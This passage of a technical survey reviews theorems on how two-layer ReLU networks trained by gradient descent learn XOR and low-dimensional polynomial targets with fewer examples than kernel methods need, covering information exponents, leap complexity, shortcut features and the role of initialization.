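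For larger networks, *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes each local minimum exactly by a small set of summary statistics, and shows that the minima correspond to attracting points of SGD that uses each example once. The minima fall into discrete families, and extra student neurons make the global minima easier to reach. But Xu and Du's result suggests that extra neurons may slow the final phase of convergence, at least when the teacher has only one neuron.

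## Learning XOR and other targets that no linear rule fits

The theorems about one or two teacher neurons do not establish how many examples training needs. For the XOR ("exclusive or") classification task, researchers have proved bounds on this number, both for trained networks and for methods with fixed features.

Each input has d coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is y = −x_1 x_2. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they agree. The other d − 2 coordinates do not affect the label, but the learner is not told which two do.

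### Linear rules and fixed kernels

XOR gives the inputs x and −x the same label, but a linear rule through the origin gives them opposite predictions, so it is wrong on one of the two. Every such rule therefore has an error of 50 percent, and a guarantee relative to OPT, the best linear error, does not ensure anything better than random guessing. A rule with an offset can get three of the four combinations of x_1 and x_2 right, but not all four.

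Four ReLU neurons are enough. With μ_1 = (1, −1, 0, …, 0) and μ_2 = (1, 1, 0, …, 0), the network

½ [σ(μ_1 · x) + σ(−μ_1 · x) − σ(μ_2 · x) − σ(−μ_2 · x)] = ½ (|x_1 − x_2| − |x_1 + x_2|)

equals the label on every input. Training has to find these four directions in a d-dimensional space.

A kernel method trained on n examples returns a weighted sum of the functions K(x, x_i), one per training input. These functions span a space of dimension at most n that does not depend on the labels. There are d(d − 1)/2 possible XOR targets, one for each pair of coordinates, and any two are uncorrelated on uniform inputs, so the squared lengths of their projections onto an n-dimensional space add up to at most n. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) uses this to show that a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε) d(d − 1)/2 examples to reach squared error ε on all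 of them, where always predicting zero has error 1. For d = 1,000 and ε = ½, this is about 250,000 examples.

A classifier only has to get the target's sign right, which could be easier than matching its values. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that on a rotated version of XOR, with up to about d² training examples, every weighted sum of neural tangent kernel functions has a test error above some constant, with high probability. A ReLU network with at least four neurons that minimizes the logistic loss plus a tiny weight penalty has a test error of order √(d/n) with n examples, so it needs only about d of them. However, gradient descent may not find the minimizing weights. The paper's proof that training succeeds covers only infinitely wide networks trained with a noisy form of gradient descent.

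### Amplifying weak features

An easier version of XOR has clusters. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Random Feature Amplification*, place four clusters at ±μ_1 and ±μ_2, now two orthogonal directions of length 1, with true label +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. An adversary then flips some of the labels. Gradient descent trains the first layer on the logistic loss, always using the same n examples, while the second-layer weights stay at ±1/√m. For a large constant C and a failure probability of 4δ, the theorem assumes that

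- each cluster has a variance of at most 1/(C²d) in every direction, so most inputs lie close to their center;
- the adversary flips at most a fraction 1/C of the labels;
- the width m is at least C log(1/δ), and n is at least C log(m/δ);
- the starting weights are Gaussian with variance at most 1/(C⁴md), which may be arbitrarily small but not zero;
- the step size η is between 1/(2√C) and 1/√C, and training stops after 1 + 1/(4η) steps.

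The trained network then gives every training example its true label, including those whose labels were flipped, and its test error is at most the noise rate plus C√(log(1/δ)/n). The dimension d does not appear in this bound.

The proof follows neurons that start barely better than random. Suppose that d = 10,000, the clusters have standard deviation 0.01 in each direction (the theorem requires somewhat less), and all labels are correct. A random neuron typically has a cosine of about 1/√d = 0.01 with μ_1. Consider a neuron with a positive output weight, a cosine of 0.01 with μ_1 and a cosine of 0.005 with μ_2. It is active on 84 percent of the cluster at μ_1 and 16 percent of the cluster at −μ_1. Both clusters have positive labels, so each pulls the neuron toward itself, but the pull toward μ_1 is stronger because the neuron is active on more of that cluster. The neuron is also active on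 69 percent of the cluster at μ_2 and 31 percent of the one at −μ_2. The negative labels of these two clusters push it, on balance, away from μ_2. The step is much larger than the starting weights, so after one step on 1,000 examples the neuron's cosine with μ_1 is about 0.87.

From then on the neuron is active on the whole cluster at μ_1 and on none of the cluster at −μ_1, so it grows along μ_1 at every step. Its component along μ_2 stays small because if the neuron turns toward −μ_2, it becomes active on the cluster there, and the negative labels push it back. The network ends up close to |μ_1 · x| − |μ_2 · x|. Flipped labels are a minority in every cluster, so they slow this process but don't reverse it.

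The proof requires the random neurons to split among the four directions evenly to about one part in 30 billion, which takes more than 10^21 neurons. Far fewer neurons were enough in a two-dimensional experiment, where 500 neurons trained on 5,000 examples with 15 percent of the labels flipped recovered every true label. Stopping early matters because in longer runs the networks also fitted the flipped labels. Test accuracy then fell when there were many more examples than dimensions, but not when there were many more dimensions than examples.

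These networks pass the direct test of feature learning and clearly outperform linear rules through the origin. But the theorem does not show that they outperform kernels. Inputs from the same cluster are much closer to each other than to inputs from other clusters, so a fixed kernel should also succeed with few examples.

### XOR with about d examples

On the original XOR task, the noise coordinates are as large as the two that determine the label. With d = 10,000, a neuron whose cosine with μ_1 is 0.01 is active on 50.6 percent of the inputs with (x_1, x_2) = (1, −1) and on 49.4 percent of those with (−1, 1). Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that SGD training both layers of a ReLU network together on the logistic loss can still learn the task from about d examples, up to powers of log d. This number of examples is close to the smallest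 possible for any algorithm that treats all input directions alike.

The network has the mean-field factor 1/m, and its width m can be anything from 1/θ to d^C, where θ = 1/(log d)^C for some constant C. Each w_j starts at a random point on a sphere with radius θ/√m, and a_j starts at ±‖w_j‖ with a random sign. Each step uses a fresh batch of at least d/θ examples.

While the network is small, the neurons barely affect one another. Consider two inputs that differ only in the signs of x_1 and x_2. They have the same label, so if the neuron is active on both, their pulls in the first two coordinates cancel. A pair contributes only if the sign change switches the neuron on or off, which has a probability proportional to the neuron's component along μ_1 or μ_2. For a neuron with a_j > 0, let s be the component along μ_1 and o the one along μ_2 (for a_j < 0 the roles swap). Then

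ds/dt ≈ s/√(2π) and do/dt ≈ −o/√(2π).

The useful component s grows like e^(0.4t). It starts at about ‖w_j‖/√d, so it needs a time of about 1.25 log d, or 11.5 for d = 10,000, to grow as large as the rest of the neuron. The infinite-width approximation is accurate only for a time that does not grow with d, so Glasgow could not use it here.

The batch size b must exceed d because the average pull along μ_1 is of order |a_j|/√d, while the random error from b examples is of order |a_j|/√b. The argument relies on fresh examples, which make the current weights independent of the batch, so only the error along a few given directions matters. If SGD reused its examples, the proof would have to bound the error at all possible weights at once. The standard way of doing this takes about d² examples, as many as a kernel method needs.

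In the second phase, at least a tenth of the neurons point mainly along each of the four directions, and SGD tunes their sizes. A neuron along μ_1 is active on nearly all the inputs it should respond to, and its weights w_j and a_j both grow at a rate proportional to the remaining error on those inputs. Directions with a larger error therefore catch up with the others. Training the second layer helps because a neuron with a large a_j also gets larger updates to w_j, so the well-aligned neurons grow exponentially and outgrow the others. With a fixed second layer, Glasgow could not rule out that the badly aligned neurons grow just as fast. The loss at the end of this phase tends to zero as d grows.

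The logarithms matter, because the proof does not give a value for C. If C were 2, the total number of examples would be about 2d(log d)⁵, which is below d²/2 only when d exceeds about three million.

### Inputs near the boundary, and a shortcut

On Boolean inputs every example is equally far from the decision boundary, but with Gaussian inputs and the label −sign(x_1 x_2), many examples are arbitrarily close to it. Glasgow did not see how to extend the second phase to that case, because the neurons could turn the wrong way if the four groups became unbalanced. Braun and Imaizumi (2026) proved in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* that the groups stay nearly balanced, even though individual neurons within a group grow at different rates. They keep the small random start, the fresh batches and joint training of both layers, and the number of examples is again d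 times a power of log d. The useful component grows at a rate of 0.25 instead of 0.4. Inputs at more than a fixed distance from the boundary get the right label with probability approaching 1, but the bound on the loss shrinks only like 1/√(log log d), so going from a thousand dimensions to a million lowers it by about 14 percent.

SGD can fail to learn XOR if the data also contain an easier feature that usually matches the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies data where the label is still −x_1 x_2, but the coordinate x_3 equals the label except on a fraction λ of the inputs. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, the trained network's accuracy tends to 100 percent on the inputs where x_3 agrees with the label and to zero on the rest. The network learns the linear rule sign(x_3), even though training lasts about as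 long as Glasgow's networks need to learn XOR.

At a random start, the pull along the linear feature x_3 is of order |a_j|, √d times as strong as the pull toward the XOR directions. Once x_3 fits most examples, their errors shrink, and so does the signal for learning XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that, with a constant λ, the network eventually learns XOR too, in a separate group of neurons, without forgetting x_3.

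### Information exponent and leap complexity

The size of the signal at a random start also determines how hard other targets are to learn. Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian and the target is g(v · x) for one unknown unit vector v. One can write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, He_1(z) = z, He_2(z) = z² − 1, He_3(z) = z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated with each other under the Gaussian distribution. For the ReLU,

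σ(z) = 0.399 + 0.5 He_1(z) + 0.199 He_2(z) + 0 · He_3(z) + …

Since |z| = 2σ(z) − z, the linear term cancels in the absolute value:

|z| = 0.798 + 0 · He_1(z) + 0.399 He_2(z) + …

If a neuron has cosine c with v, the term of degree k contributes to its correlation with the target in proportion to c^k. The information exponent is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 with a nonzero contribution. For a ReLU neuron, it is 1 when the target is σ(v · x) and 2 when the target is |v · x|. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced it in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* as the degree of the first nonzero term in the expansion of the population loss around c = 0.

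They showed that a single neuron of fixed length, trained on one fresh example at a time, needs about d examples if the exponent k is 1, d log d if it is 2, and d^(k−1) if it is 3 or more, up to logarithmic factors. At a random start, the neuron's correlation c with v is about 1/√d and the average gradient toward v is of order c^(k−1), so averaging out the noise takes about d^(k−1) examples. With d = 10,000, k = 1, 2 and 3 take about 10,000, 92,000 and 100 million examples. For k ≥ 2, almost all of these are used in the initial search, before the neuron has a noticeable correlation with v. After that, order d more are enough.

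In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define the leap complexity of targets that depend on several directions. They write the target as a sum of products of coordinates and order the terms to introduce new coordinates as gradually as possible. The leap L is the largest number of new coordinates that any one term introduces. The target x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 has leap 1, XOR has leap 2, and x_1x_2x_3 alone has leap 3. For Gaussian inputs, a coordinate that first appears through He_k counts k times. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns −x_1x_2 into ½He_2(v) − ½He_2(u), with u = (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and v = (x_1 − x_2)/√2, and the leap is still 2. Li and colleagues show that the teacher with two ReLU neurons also has leap 2, with leap 1 along the bisector and leap 2 along the difference.

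Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks learn almost every such target in about d^(L−1) steps of SGD with fresh examples, or about d steps if L = 1. Kernel methods need about d^D examples for a target of degree D, whatever its leap. For d = 1,000, a kernel needs about 10^12 examples both for x_1x_2x_3x_4 and for the staircase x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4. If the conjecture holds, SGD would need about 10^9 for the first and 1,000 for the second, because learning each term of the staircase helps it find the next coordinate. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for a class of targets with Gaussian inputs, using smooth activations and a modified form of SGD. They also conjecture that reusing examples lowers the number needed to about d^(L/2) for L ≥ 2.

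### One large step

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved that ReLU networks can learn a broad class of polynomials from fewer examples than kernel methods need. Each polynomial has degree p and depends on only r directions of a d-dimensional Gaussian input. The network needs about d²r + dr^p examples, while a kernel method needs about d^p. With d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 6, and ignoring constants, that is about two million examples for the network and 10^18 for the kernel method.

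Their algorithm differs from ordinary training in several ways. It first subtracts the average and the best linear fit from the labels. The neurons start in pairs that cancel, so the network's initial output is zero. The first layer then takes a single gradient step with a step size of about √d, and a weight penalty in that step exactly cancels the starting weights, leaving only the gradient. The algorithm then draws new random biases and trains only the second layer.

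The single step works because the gradient for w_j is, up to smaller terms, proportional to Hw_j, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. This vector lies in the space of the r relevant directions. For XOR, H has eigenvalue +1 along μ_1 and −1 along μ_2, which gives Glasgow's growth law again. Damian and colleagues apply H once, while Glasgow's SGD applies it many times in small steps. Applying H only once requires many samples, with n about d², because Hw_j has length of order 1/√d and the random error has length √(d/n).

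H must have rank r to reveal all the relevant directions. The target He_3(v · x), for instance, has H = 0. Damian and colleagues prove a lower bound for a family of such polynomials, which suggests that any gradient-based method needs at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn them.

They also proved that, after training on one target, the network can learn another polynomial in the same r directions by keeping its learned features and retraining only the second layer. This takes about r^p examples, which is 64 in the example above and does not depend on d.

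### Recent theorems that drop some of the changes

Taking several gradient steps on the first layer can lower the number of samples needed from d² to about d. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* for polynomial targets that satisfy a condition similar to the one on H. Repeated steps suppress the noise but eventually turn every neuron toward the strongest direction, so training must stop at an intermediate time. They still train one layer at a time, and the activation must be smooth with zero slope at zero, which excludes the ReLU.

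*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies plain gradient descent on a fixed training set whose size is proportional to d, and finds the threshold at which the neurons begin to correlate with a hidden direction. Zhang and colleagues point out that this correlation does not guarantee that the network finds all the hidden directions or learns the target.

Structure in the inputs can remove most of the dependence on d. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (May 2026), Cornacchia and Massoulié consider inputs whose d coordinates fall into N groups. The coordinates in each group are noisy copies of one hidden bit, and the label can be any function of the N bits. If N is fixed and the signal is strong, a number of examples that grows only as a power of log d is enough. The algorithm takes one step on the first layer and then trains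 the second, using fresh examples throughout. The main theorem assumes a polynomial activation and Gaussian starting weights. A second theorem covers the ReLU when all groups have the same size and every first-layer weight starts at exactly 1/√d.

In experiments, Cornacchia and Massoulié trained both layers of a ReLU network together from an ordinary random start. For the product of three hidden bits, the number of examples the network needed stayed roughly constant as d grew. Their ReLU theorem does not cover this target, which violates a condition the theorem needs because it assumes identical starting weights. They also do not prove that kernels do worse, and inputs with the same hidden bits are so similar that a kernel should also do well.

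| Result | Inputs and target | Examples | Departures from plain gradient descent on one training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | tight XOR clusters, some wrong labels | independent of d | fixed second layer, early stopping |
| Glasgow | Boolean XOR | d, up to logarithms | fresh examples |
| Braun and Imaizumi | Gaussian XOR | d, up to logarithms | fresh examples |
| Abbe and colleagues | some Gaussian targets of leap L | d^max(L−1, 1), up to logarithms | fresh examples, one layer at a time, projected steps, smooth activation |
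| Damian and colleagues | polynomials in r directions | d²r + dr^p | altered labels, one large first-layer step, then second layer |
| Zhang and colleagues | polynomials in a few directions | about d | one layer at a time, smooth activation |
| Cornacchia and Massoulié | groups of correlated coordinates | powers of log d | fresh examples, one first-layer step, then second layer |

Only the theorems by Glasgow and by Braun and Imaizumi show that a network with the exact ReLU, with both layers trained jointly, can learn from about d examples a target for which kernels need about d². These results and the one by Damian and colleagues prove feature learning in the stronger sense, an advantage over every method with fixed features.

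### How much of the start is necessary?

All three start from random weights at a chosen scale, and some variety in the starting directions is necessary. No theorem can guarantee learning XOR from every start, whatever the width. If all neurons with positive a_j start identical, they stay identical, and the network can be positive only where their shared weight vector w gives w · x > 0. XOR gives x and −x the same label, so the network is wrong on at least one of them whenever that label is +1, and its error is at least 25 percent.

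The weights also cannot start so large that training is lazy, because about d examples are not enough for a kernel method.

The exact scale of the starting weights looks more like a limit of the proofs than a requirement of training. Glasgow uses small starting weights to keep the network's output negligible, and so the neurons independent, while the useful components grow by a factor of √d. Nobody has shown that SGD fails at a moderately larger scale. The theorem of Frei and colleagues allows very small starting weights, which one large step overwrites. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, the batch size grows like 1/θ² as the scale θ shrinks, so the proof would need about d³ examples per step for a start of size 1/d, but the theorem does not show that training requires so many.

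For some targets, the distribution of the starting weights matters as well as their scale. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) studies the product of all but a few of the d coordinates. SGD on a ReLU network learns this target perfectly when the starting weights all have the same size and random signs. With Gaussian starting weights, gradient descent with limited numerical precision provably fails to learn it with the correlation loss, −y f(x).
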